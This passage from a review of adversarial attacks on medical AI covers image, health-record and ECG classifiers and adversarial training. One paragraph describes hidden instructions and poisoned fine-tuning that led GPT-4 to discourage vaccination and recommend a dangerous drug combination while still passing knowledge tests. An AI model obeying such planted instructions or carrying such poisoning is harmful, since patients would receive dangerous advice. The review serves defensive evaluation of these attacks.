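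The two figures measure different things. The 8/255 comes from another group's targeted attacks on photographs, whereas Ma and colleagues' attacks were untargeted. Making a model give one chosen answer out of many is harder than making a two-class model give the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues also found that adding classes to their chest X-ray task made untargeted attacks more successful, which suggests that untargeted attacks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be easy. Goodfellow and colleagues had already fooled a leading photograph classifier on one image by changing pixel values by the smallest step an 8-bit image allows. A fair comparison would run the same attack on medical and photograph models with the same number of classes.

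Ma and colleagues offered two explanations for the vulnerability. The first is texture. They found that the pixels to which the loss is most sensitive covered a much larger area on some medical images than on photographs, perhaps because biological tissue is finely textured everywhere. They conceded that this is only a partial explanation, since some photographs are just as textured. They preferred the second explanation, that ResNet-50 is over-parameterised for medicine, meaning it has far more adjustable weights than a simple two-class task requires. They found that the loss rose very steeply around individual medical images and stayed nearly flat around photographs. However, saying that the loss is steep nearly restates the vulnerability, and they did not train a smaller network to see whether the steepness went away.

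In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) compared ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers to a plain network with five convolutional layers. They trained each network ten times from random starting weights. On unaltered chest X-rays, all five networks scored between 96% and 98%. Under a PGD attack with ε = 1 (apparently one grey level), the five-layer network kept an accuracy of 88.37%, while ResNet-8 fell to 15.07%, ResNet-20 to 7.10%, and the two largest to less than 1%. The five-layer network also did best under attack on skin and retinal images, but there the three larger ResNets showed no steady trend. On skin images, ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20.

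These results show that two networks with the same clean accuracy can differ enormously under attack. They are weaker evidence about over-parameterisation. The tabulated values of ε are the ones at which the gap between the best and worst networks was largest. The five-layer network also differs from the ResNets in more than size, with wider filters, more pooling and no shortcut connections between layers. It is shallow but not small. Its filters measure 7 by 7 pixels and their number doubles at each layer from 32 to 512, which gives about 8.5 million weights:

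49 × (32 × 64 + 64 × 128 + 128 × 256 + 256 × 512) ≈ 8.5 million

Depth or layout may therefore explain the difference better than the number of weights. Rodriguez and colleagues advise hospitals without security expertise to choose the simplest model that performs adequately. This advice is easy to follow, but a hospital should still run its own attacks on the chosen model, because the ranking could change with another dataset.

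Ma and colleagues also found that altered medical images were easy to detect. A simple classifier that used the output of the network's second-to-last layer told altered images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98 for every attack they tried. But those attacks were designed only to fool the diagnostic network. An attacker who knew about the detector could include the detector in the loss and search for an alteration that fools both.

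*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026) repeats the claim that medical image models are especially vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and includes standardised images, scarce labels and similar backgrounds among the proposed causes. The experiments above show only that undefended medical classifiers fail under very small white-box alterations.

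### What the attacker has to know

A real attacker rarely has white-box access. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) measured how much less effective a transferred attack becomes when the substitute model differs from the target. The attacker could not query the target. The experiments used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph node tissue, and tested two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.

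They set ε to about 2.5 grey levels, the largest limit at which the changes still looked subtle to them on all three kinds of image. Changes at this limit were more noticeable on X-rays than on the other two. As a control, they randomly shuffled each alteration's pixel values, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. The shuffled alterations lowered the AUC by at most 0.01. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD and the two designs.

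| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target with random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both random, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Pre-trained target, random substitute, same design | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Both pre-trained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
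| Both random, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Both random, same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both random, different designs and training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Pre-training both the target and the substitute model on ImageNet made attacks on the retinal model far more effective, even when the two had different architectures. The damage came from the similarity between the models rather than from pre-training itself, since the pre-trained retinal model kept an AUC of 0.80 when the substitute was randomly initialised. On lymph node tissue, shared pre-training weakened the attack when both networks had the same architecture. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the effect was larger where pre-training helped more. Pre-training raised clean AUC by 0.08 on retinal images, by 0.03 on X-rays and not at all on tissue. They suggest that a network that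 gains more from ImageNet also keeps more of what it learned there, and so is more similar to other networks that started from the same weights.

Keeping the training data private also weakened the attacks. When the substitute model had the same design as the target but was trained on data from different patients in the same collection, the target's AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinal images and from 0.41 to 0.67 on tissue images. Earlier medical studies of transferred attacks assumed that the attacker had the target's training data, so they probably overstated the danger from outsiders.

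A hospital with little data has a harder choice between accuracy and robustness. With about 3,900 retinal images for training and validation, a randomly initialised network was almost immune to attacks transferred from a substitute model, but its AUC on clean images was only 0.61. The pre-trained version reached 0.88 on clean images but fell to 0.13 under attack when the substitute had the same architecture and pre-training.

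Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems keep the design and training data confidential, and avoid standard components where this does not greatly reduce performance. They would still publish the test methods and test data. Confidentiality offers only modest protection, because even when the attacker's model had a different design and different training images, the attack lowered the retinal model's AUC from 0.86 to 0.66, which would be a serious clinical failure. The experiments also excluded attackers who can query the model, for whom secrecy about its design matters less.

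In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to newer designs, testing four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They used four medical datasets, seven attacks and five values of ε, for a total of 3,500 combinations. Transferred attacks succeeded 91% to 93% of the time between different transformers and 72% to 82% of the time between different convolutional networks. They did not test transfer between the two families. Success hardly changed as ε rose from 2/255 to 32/255 and was almost uncorrelated with how visible the alteration was. They concluded that a success rate is uninformative unless reported with the size and visibility of the alteration.

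Reporting all of these is good practice, but the numbers behind the conclusion are doubtful. Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights "without fine-tuning", so the networks had never been trained on the medical tasks. They counted an attack as successful whenever the altered image received a wrong label, and they give no accuracy for unaltered images. A model that guesses at random among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time even without an attack. One would expect such models to show high attack success regardless of ε. Bortsova and colleagues attacked networks that had been trained on their tasks, and a larger ε generally did more damage. On lymph node tissue, for example, the AUC under a transferred PGD attack fell from 0.73 to 0.36 as ε grew sixfold.

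An attack combining several substitute models reached 92%, compared with about 81% for single substitutes. This result needs similar caution because the combined attack used the gradients of every model in the family, apparently including the target. The study therefore does not settle whether medical transformers are more exposed to transferred attacks than convolutional networks.

### X-rays redrawn by an image generator

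The image generator with which Pal and colleagues redrew X-rays is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can use a text prompt to guide what it restores. Their attack works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray, and the attack adds noise to the compressed version.
2. Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, removes the noise under the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word with no fixed meaning.
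3. A decoder turns the result back into an X-ray, and the target classifier reads it.
4. The gradient of the classifier's loss flows back through the generator to the text encoder, which changes what the prompt means to the generator. The generator and the classifier stay fixed.

The attack repeats this until the classifier fails. In the single-disease task, it then keeps the successful image closest to the original. In the multi-disease task, the attack succeeds only if the classifier misses every disease recorded for that patient, and a second loss term penalises visible differences from the original. The attack is white-box because it needs the classifier's gradient.

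On the many-disease task, the attack lowered the three classifiers' AUC from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. Pal and colleagues report that it did more damage than PGD and that the redrawn images also looked more like the originals. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage. In the single-disease task, PGD lowered a ResNet's AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, while the one-step FGSM lowered it to 0.733. This fails a standard check listed by Bortsova and colleagues, that an iterative white-box attack such as PGD should outperform a one-step attack. Pal and colleagues probably ran PGD with poor settings, since it had reduced the AUC of Finlayson and colleagues' undefended networks to zero.

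The experiment also lacks a control that redraws the X-rays with an ordinary prompt. Compressing an X-ray, adding noise and restoring it can blur fine detail even when the prompt is harmless, and this may cause some of the fall in AUC. The control would separate this blurring from the effect of the prompt. Bortsova and colleagues used shuffled alterations for a similar purpose.

Pal and colleagues then tried several defences on the many-disease task. The AUCs for the undefended model match those of their EfficientNet classifier, which had a clean AUC of 0.799.

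| Defence | AUC under PGD | AUC on redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.533 | 0.465 |
| Retraining with 50% adversarial examples | 0.577 | 0.494 |
| Retraining with 75% adversarial examples | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Smoothing and compression remove fine noise, but a redrawn image contains little of it. Retraining helped more, but even with 75% adversarial examples it recovered only about a quarter of the AUC lost to the attack and left the classifier barely better than chance. Pal and colleagues call this adversarial training, though the method they describe adds finished adversarial images to the training set, which is weaker than running a new attack against the network at every stage of training. The result shows that this simpler method is inadequate and leaves open how well the full method would work.

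The redrawn X-rays may no longer show the same disease. The attack's loss rewards any image for which the classifier no longer predicts the patient's diseases, so the generator can succeed by removing the visible signs of disease as well as by misleading the classifier. The penalties for differing from the original discourage large changes, but they measure overall resemblance and not whether a small lesion has disappeared.

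Only a human reading can distinguish the two cases. The clinician's reading changed for about a quarter of the many-disease images, so the fall in AUC and the failure of the defences on that task may partly reflect real changes in what the X-rays show. Pal and colleagues describe the clinical check as an initial one that needs more radiologists and a measure of their agreement. It also needs a baseline, because a clinician may read the same unaltered X-ray differently the second time. A more convincing test would show several radiologists a mix of original, harmlessly redrawn and adversarial images without telling them which is which, then calculate the AUC only on images whose diagnosis they agree has not changed.

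## Attacking models that read patient records and ECGs

An attack on an X-ray can treat every pixel alike, because all pixels share one scale and changing one by two grey levels rarely makes it inconsistent with its neighbours. Patient records have no common scale. A rise of 2 beats per minute in heart rate usually matters little, while a rise of 2 mmol/L in potassium can be an emergency. Diagnosis codes are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust them in small steps along a gradient. Many other entries were filled in because measurements were missing.

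Measurements also constrain one another. The acidity of blood (pH) depends on its bicarbonate, in mmol/L, and on the pressure of its carbon dioxide (PaCO₂), in mmHg:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO₂))

With a bicarbonate of 24 and a PaCO₂ of 40, the pH is 7.40. If an attacker raises the PaCO₂ to 50 without changing the bicarbonate, the pH should fall to 7.30. If the record still shows 7.40, the three values cannot all be correct, and a simple software check would catch the inconsistency.

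### A sparse attack on intensive care records

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that predicts death in hospital. They took 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays. Each record covered six vital signs and 13 laboratory tests over 48 hours, for a total of 912 entries per patient. The model, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) of the kind Harutyunyan and colleagues used, reached an AUC of 0.909. Only 41% of the patients it flagged died, partly because deaths made up 11.1% of the data.

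Sun and colleagues rescaled every variable so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. They then looked for an attack that changes few entries, reasoning that many simultaneous changes could give the patient a disease that was never there. If X is the original record, X̃ the altered one, y the model's current prediction and ỹ the prediction the attacker wants, the attack minimises

max{Z(X̃)_y − Z(X̃)_ỹ, −κ} + λ · Σ|X̃ᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ|

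Z denotes the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. The first term decreases as the target prediction's score rises relative to the current prediction's, and stops decreasing once the target's score is higher by κ, which is usually set to 0. The second term penalises the l1 norm of the alteration, with weight λ.

The search repeats two steps until the prediction flips. It first moves the record a short way in the direction that lowers the first term. It then takes each entry's total deviation d from the original and applies soft thresholding:

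d′ = sign(d) · max(|d| − λ, 0)

Suppose λ is 0.01. A deviation of 0.008 in heart rate goes back to zero, and a deviation of 0.060 in sodium shrinks to 0.050. Entries therefore stay altered only where the gradient pushes hard and repeatedly. (The formula printed in the paper keeps only increases, but the attack also produced decreases, so Sun and colleagues presumably used the two-sided rule given here.)

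A larger λ gives fewer but bigger changes. Sun and colleagues ran the attack with several values and kept the record with the lowest √(M² + 2P²), where M is the largest change to any entry and P is the share of entries changed. They doubled the weight on P² because they cared more about sparsity, but this has little effect in practice. With M = 0.15 and P = 0.03, the sparsity term is only 7% of the sum under the root.

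For more than half of the patients correctly predicted to survive, the attack changed the model's prediction to death by altering about 27 of the 912 entries (3%), each by less than 0.15. It was harder to make the model predict survival for a dying patient. That is mildly reassuring, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed death, and this model already raised many false alarms.

Sun and colleagues wanted to use the attack as a screening tool that shows which measurements a hospital should take most care over. They gave each combination of hour and measurement a susceptibility score:

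S = (largest change in any patient) × (share of patients in whom the attack changed this entry)

If the largest change to an entry is 0.30 and the attack altered that entry in 10% of patients, the entry's score is 0.03. Adding the scores across all 48 hours gives the measurement's overall score. Sodium (0.64), PaCO₂ (0.61) and bicarbonate (0.57) ranked highest when the attack changed the prediction from survival to death, and creatinine (1.95) and sodium (1.48) ranked highest when it changed the prediction from death to survival. Temperature ranked near the bottom in both cases. The attack mostly altered measurements from recent hours, as expected for a network that can gradually lose information from earlier ones.

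Sun and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use such scores to decide how often to repeat a blood test, but the score is a weak basis for that decision. Its first factor is a maximum, so a single unusual patient can double it. Its second counts how often an optimiser picked an entry, which may have little to do with how often a laboratory gets that test wrong.

### Whether the changes are small

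A change of 0.15 sounds minor, but it means 15% of the distance between the lowest and highest values left after the removal of outliers. Suppose the remaining sodium values run from 125 to 150 mmol/L. The change is then

0.15 × (150 − 125) = 3.75 mmol/L

Suppose also that results from repeated tests on the same blood sample have a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L. An error of 3.75 mmol/L or more would then occur by chance in fewer than one test in 5,000. A change this large is therefore too big to pass as ordinary laboratory error, though a mislabelled or contaminated sample could cause it.

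The clinical meaning of a change depends on the starting value. The normal range for sodium is roughly 135 to 145 mmol/L. A fall from 142 to 138.25 stays within that range, while a fall from 137 to 133.25 produces mild hyponatraemia (low sodium), which a doctor might investigate. Both falls are the same size, so no single limit on the rescaled value can separate them. But 0.15 is an upper limit, and Sun and colleagues put the average change below 0.02. If that average covers only the altered entries, a typical change to sodium would be at most 0.5 mmol/L, well within the assumed laboratory error.

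Sun and colleagues replaced missing values with the average of the patient's available ones, so an error in one blood test also changes the filled values. If a patient has three sodium results in 48 hours, 138, 140 and 142, the other 45 hours are filled with 140. If the laboratory misreports the last result as 138.25, the average and all 45 filled values fall by 1.25. That one mistake changes 46 entries, or 5% of the record. The attack can instead change one filled hour and leave the rest alone, which no error in a blood test could do. It therefore fits an intruder who edits the model's final input, but is a poor guide to what happens when somebody mistypes a result.

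Sparsity can also make a record less believable. The 19 variables include PaCO₂, bicarbonate and pH, which are physiologically linked. Penalising each change favours attacks that alter one of these and leave the other two unchanged, and nothing in the objective prevents this.

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, tried to prevent such contradictions when attacking a system that chooses which health question to ask next and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu wrote 247 rules, including limits on single values, expected correlations, and conditions such as "a pregnant patient is female and aged 15 to 50". After each step, the attack moved the altered answers to the nearest set that satisfied the rules. With white-box access, success rates still ranged from 33.08% for the one-step FGSM to 64.70% for AutoAttack.

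The rules are questionable. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, which would exclude the real readings of millions of people with hypertension. Another requires every patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to have smoked or worked with harmful substances, although some have done neither. Developers can easily test such rules on unaltered records. A rule that rejects many real patients is too strict, and an attack limited by it will miss changes that could really occur.

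### Replacing diagnosis codes

Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, attacked models that read a patient's history as a series of visits, each with a handful of diagnosis codes. They used insurance claims to predict heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. The attack is black-box, but it needs the model's numerical risk score as well as its yes-or-no answer. It proceeds as follows:

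1. It estimates how much each visit matters from how far the risk score moves when that visit joins the earlier ones, and how much each code matters from how far the score moves when the code is deleted.
2. It picks a visit at random, then a code within it, favouring those that matter most.
3. It tries up to ten substitute codes and keeps the one that moves the score furthest.
4. It uses the size of that movement as a reward, which makes productive positions more likely in later rounds.

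The attack may change at most five codes and must replace each with another from the same diagnostic category, limits meant to keep the record believable.

Ye and colleagues tested three models on each disease. On average, the attack flipped a correct prediction for 11.83% of the heart failure test patients, 14.55% of the kidney patients and 15.30% of the dementia patients, compared with about 1% for random substitutions. These percentages count all test patients, including those the model had already misclassified, so they equal the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Individual results ranged from 3.46% to 26.83%. Raising the limit from five changes to 15 increased the success rate against the most vulnerable heart failure model from 23.05% to 30.52%.

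These rates are far below those of white-box attacks on images, and the difference in access explains only part of the gap. When Ye and colleagues ran LAVA, a white-box attack on diagnosis codes, against one of the three models, it succeeded more often than the attack described above on heart failure (12.34% against 8.98%) but less often on dementia (11.39% against 14.68%). An attacker limited to five substitutions has far fewer options than one who can slightly change 50,176 pixels. Even a 12% success rate is still a concern for the developer of a claims model, because a billing company could run the attack on thousands of claims.

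On the evidence from Ye and colleagues, the choice of architecture is not a dependable defence. They recommend transformers, which process all visits in parallel, because the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time against one transformer on heart failure and dementia. On kidney disease, however, the same transformer lost 12.93 points, while an older recurrent network lost only 8.84.

In one of their examples, the attack lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33 with three substitutions that the category rule allowed. The attack replaced low back pain with a neck syndrome, one chronic airway disease with another, and alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence in remission. Each substitute is reasonable alone. But the attack changed the alcohol code only at the second visit, and the next two visits still recorded active abuse. The rule compares each code only with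 the one it replaces, whereas a human auditor would probably check the rest of the history.

### Reversing a survival ranking

A survival model estimates how long a patient has before some event, and hospitals can use it to decide which patients are most urgent. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) attacked four such models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They measured the effect with the c-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order. As with the AUC, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

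The attack may add, remove or replace diagnosis and drug codes. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues used two filters to keep the edits believable. A new code must belong to the same group as an existing one and often occur with it, which rules out giving one patient both type 1 and type 2 diabetes. The whole edited record must also score at least 0.90 for similarity to the original, as measured by a neural network trained to summarise patient histories. The method sets no maximum number of edits.

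| Survival model | c-index, no attack | Random edits | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.084 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.057 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.475 | 0.059 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.332 | 0.069 |

A c-index near zero means that the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. The attack did not use the model's internals, but it had two advantages that a real attacker would lack. It used data on which patients later developed kidney injury, and when, to decide whose predicted time to raise or lower, and it edited the whole group's records together. In a separate test limited to patients who did develop kidney injury, the c-index of CoxCC fell only from 0.549 to 0.455, though those of N-MTLR and DeepHit still dropped below 0.07.

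The code that Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues added most often, in 12.4% of their adversarial attacks, was for a heart attack, even though they call the edits subtle. They cite research showing that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold. It is therefore reasonable for a model to move a patient up the list when the record falsely includes a heart attack, much as it is reasonable for a radiologist to report a forged tumour.

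This exposes a weakness in the usual definition of an adversarial example when the label is a future event. Editing a record does not change whether the patient later develops kidney injury, so the label stays the same however large the edit. A stricter definition would require that a clinician reading both versions estimate the same risk. Adding a heart attack that never happened fails that condition, while swapping one back pain code for another would normally meet it.

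### Smoothed attacks on ECGs

Researchers who attack ECG models have shown their altered recordings to clinicians. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues used 8,528 single-lead recordings, the kind a smartwatch makes, each lasting 9 to 60 seconds. Their network sorted these into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise, with 88% accuracy. The 2019 text is a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020.

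PGD works against such a network but leaves visible traces. Because it moves each sample up or down by a fixed step, it adds small square waves to a curve that should be smooth. Han and colleagues therefore smoothed the alteration with five bell-shaped averaging windows, called Gaussian kernels:

x_adv = x + (1/5) · Σ (θ ⊛ Kᵢ)

Here θ is the raw alteration, Kᵢ is one of the kernels, and ⊛ replaces each point of θ with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack runs PGD on θ with the smoothing included, so it finds alterations that keep their effect after smoothing. Smoothing a finished alteration would instead erase much of its effect. For example, if an attack adds +10 and −10 to alternate samples, a plain average over five neighbouring samples reduces each change to a magnitude of 2, but it leaves a shift of +10 across all five unchanged.

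The attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists, one of them a cardiac electrophysiologist, then compared 250 altered recordings with their originals. On average, they judged 246.5 pairs to show the same class of rhythm. Han and colleagues also asked the specialists to pick out the altered recording in a pair. The specialists were right 95% of the time when ordinary PGD had altered the recording and 62% of the time when the smoothed attack had.

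Guessing would give 50%, so the smoothed alterations were hard to spot but not quite as "indistinguishable" as Han and colleagues describe them. The rhythm test was also lenient, because the specialists saw both versions and only had to decide whether they matched. *ECGadv* (2019) reports a stricter test, in which three cardiologists classified 48 original and altered recordings in shuffled order and gave each altered recording the same labels as its original. They attributed the small disturbances to instrument noise. They relied on the intervals between peaks, while the attack mostly altered the valleys.

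Han and colleagues also tested whether random noise would undo the alterations. They added noise to one altered recording, smoothed it again and repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misread every version. Across the test set, recordings remained adversarial after such noise in 87.6% of cases. A little extra interference would therefore not reliably undo an attack. These results do not show that interference alone would cause a misreading, because each recording started from a deliberately chosen alteration.

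Such an attack would be difficult to carry out. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that the researchers themselves thought a hacker would struggle to repeat it on a real device, because it requires direct access to the data. A universal alteration, computed in advance, removes part of this obstacle. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, built one for 12-lead ECGs, limited to slow, smooth changes of at most 0.1 mV in some leads and 0.2 mV in others. It fooled the network they built it on 82.46% of the time. Against a second architecture it succeeded 58.09% of the time, compared with 16.60% for a similar alteration that they filtered only after computing it. This supports smoothing the alteration while computing it, although the filtered version did slightly better on a third architecture.

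In 90.2% of the successful attacks, the network diagnosed a heart attack. Jia and Liao explain that the alteration imitates a raised ST segment, the part of the trace that doctors check for signs of one. They limited the changes to 0.1 and 0.2 mV, which are close to the elevations at which a cardiologist would begin to suspect a heart attack. Cardiologists who reviewed the changes found them consistent with real disease, so many of these recordings are forgeries rather than adversarial examples.

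An attacker may not need to alter the ECG trace. *ConformalShift* (2026) describes an attack on a monitor that adjusts itself as confirmed diagnoses arrive after a delay. The attack reorders earlier, genuine events, which suppresses the monitor's response to a later ventricular event. All the waveforms and labels remain authentic, so the attack would stay within any limit on the size of changes to the signal.

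### Language models that read clinical text

Attacks on language models are even less like small alterations to the input. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues gave hospital notes to models that are now outdated, including GPT-4, and added an instruction that the user of a finished product might never see. An instruction to argue against vaccination cut the share of patients for whom GPT-4 recommended a COVID-19 vaccine from 100% to 3.98%. An instruction to add ibuprofen and warfarin, which are dangerous together, raised the share of answers containing a dangerous drug combination from 0.50% to 80.60%. Fine-tuning GPT-4 on poisoned examples (notes paired with harmful answers) had nearly the same effect without any added instruction. A similarly poisoned GPT-4o scored about as well as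 a clean one on most tests of medical knowledge, so routine testing might not reveal the tampering. Rewording the input lowered the success rate of inserted instructions by 33 percentage points on GPT-4o but by only 6 on Llama 3.3, an open model. In the journal's *Peer Review File* for the paper, a referee objected that conflicting instructions are just bad prompting. Yang and colleagues replied that the developer of a medical application can hide the instructions from its users. The referee accepted this but asked for a more specific title.

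An ε limit does not describe either attack. The instruction works through its meaning, so its length is a poor guide to its effect, and one short sentence can reverse every recommendation. Poisoned fine-tuning leaves the patient's note unchanged, so the model fails at ε = 0. The same is true of the attack in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, which plants false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. A hospital has to control who can write the instructions and supply the model, and training on altered notes cannot replace that control. For changes to the text itself, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) grades attacks by clinical plausibility instead of size. It ranks typing errors and false statements by patients above logic puzzles. This scale depends on judgement and gives no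 guarantee, but it reflects what a clinical model will meet better than a count of altered words does.

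## Robust optimisation: training against the worst permitted change

The attacks on images, records and ECGs succeed because ordinary training sets no limit on the loss at inputs very close to the recorded ones. Robust optimisation is meant to add that limit.

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald studied decisions that minimise the maximum risk, and operations researchers later built a field on the same principle. In that field, an uncertainty set is the range of values that an unknown quantity may take. In radiotherapy, for example, the set might contain every patient position within 5 mm of the planned one. Suppose plan A delivers 60 gray to the tumour when the patient lies exactly as planned and 45 at the worst displacement, while plan B delivers 57 and 54. If most patients lie almost exactly as planned, plan A gives the higher average dose, but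 plan B is better under Wald's rule because its worst-case dose is higher.

The rule needs only the range of displacements and not their probabilities, which helps when these are unknown. But the plan it selects depends heavily on the range. If the planner allows for displacements of 50 mm, the rule may select a plan that irradiates a large part of the body to guard against a displacement that never happens.

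### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied this rule to neural networks. If θ stands for the network's weights, S for the perturbation set and L for the loss, the developer looks for the weights that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the alteration δ that most increases the current network's loss on each patient's input. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. E denotes the average over patients, so a network can have a low average loss and still fail a small group of them. Distributionally robust optimisation addresses that problem.

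Solving the inner problem exactly would give a guarantee. If a patient's worst-case cross-entropy loss is below 0.69, the model gives the correct label a probability above 50% under every alteration in the set.

### The linear case

For a linear model, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the score be w·x + b and the label y be +1 or −1. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the model is right, and the loss falls as the margin grows. An alteration δ changes the margin by y·Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an l∞ limit, the lowest possible value of each term is −ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker reaches by moving feature i by ε against the correct answer. The worst margin is therefore

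y(w·x + b) − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

The attacker subtracts ε times the l1 norm of the weights. This term replaces an infinite set of alterations, so a developer can train a robust linear model without running any attack. In the earlier calculation for an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, this term was the 0.39 shift in the score.

The formula also shows how robust training changes a model's weights. Suppose feature i has an average of +μᵢ in sick patients and −μᵢ in healthy ones. A positive weight wᵢ adds μᵢwᵢ to the average margin, and an attack subtracts εwᵢ, so the feature is worth using only if μᵢ is greater than ε. If the features have independent noise of equal size, the best robust weights are proportional to μᵢ − ε, or zero where that is negative.

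Take a task in which half the patients are sick. One feature has a mean of ±1, and 100 weak features have means of ±0.1. Every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.15. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean:

- Its average margin is 1 × 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.
- The margin's standard deviation is √(1² + 100 × 0.1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41.
- The average margin is 2/1.41 = 1.41 standard deviations above zero, so 92% of patients receive the right answer.
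- The l1 norm of the weights is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11, so an attack subtracts 0.15 × 11 = 1.65.
- The remaining margin of 0.35 is 0.25 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy falls to 60%.

The robust classifier drops all 100 weak features, because 0.1 is less than 0.15. It uses only the strong one and scores 84% on clean data. An attack lowers that feature's mean from 1 to 0.85, which leaves an accuracy of 80%. The developer gives up 8 points of clean accuracy for 20 points of robust accuracy. Other values of ε give different bargains:

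| ε | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, clean | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92% | 85% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 92% | 1% | 84% | 69% |

At ε = 0.05, the robust classifier still uses the weak features, but with smaller weights, and the two classifiers hardly differ. If ε reached 1, no feature would be worth using and the robust classifier would do no better than guessing.

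When each feature moves up or down at random by the same 0.15, the ordinary classifier still scores 92% and the robust one 84%.

### One training step

Deep networks have no such formula, so adversarial training runs an attack at every step. Mądry and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of training images with their labels.
2. It moves each image to a random point within ε of the original.
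3. It holds the weights fixed and runs several steps of PGD on each image to raise the loss.
4. It holds the altered images fixed and calculates how the loss on them, with the original labels, depends on each weight.
5. It moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers that loss, discards the altered images and draws the next batch.

The attack always targets the current network. This matters because a network can learn to resist a fixed collection of images, such as the one Pal and colleagues used, and still be vulnerable to new ones.

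Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes, with ε set to eight grey levels. They used seven PGD steps of two levels each during training and 20 steps in the hardest test. They compared two networks, one ten times as wide as the other, and three kinds of training.

| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
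| Small, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Small, against FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Small, against PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained against FGSM scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so FGSM was not finding the worst alterations. The networks had learned to recognise the narrow range of patterns that FGSM produces, and PGD defeated them completely. At a smaller ε, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM can be adequate for training.

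PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the small network and 7.9 in the wide one. In tests on handwritten digits, very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. A hospital that plans to use adversarial training may therefore need a larger network than the simplest adequate one, which Rodriguez and colleagues recommend, because they compared networks after ordinary training.

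The digit results were much better, with 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, but they may be a poor guide to medicine. Mądry and colleagues found that the digit network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which ignored every pixel below a certain brightness. This works for digits because they are almost entirely black and white. An X-ray carries much of its information in intermediate greys, so a network that reads X-rays would have to become robust in some other way.

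### Why the gradient at the worst alteration

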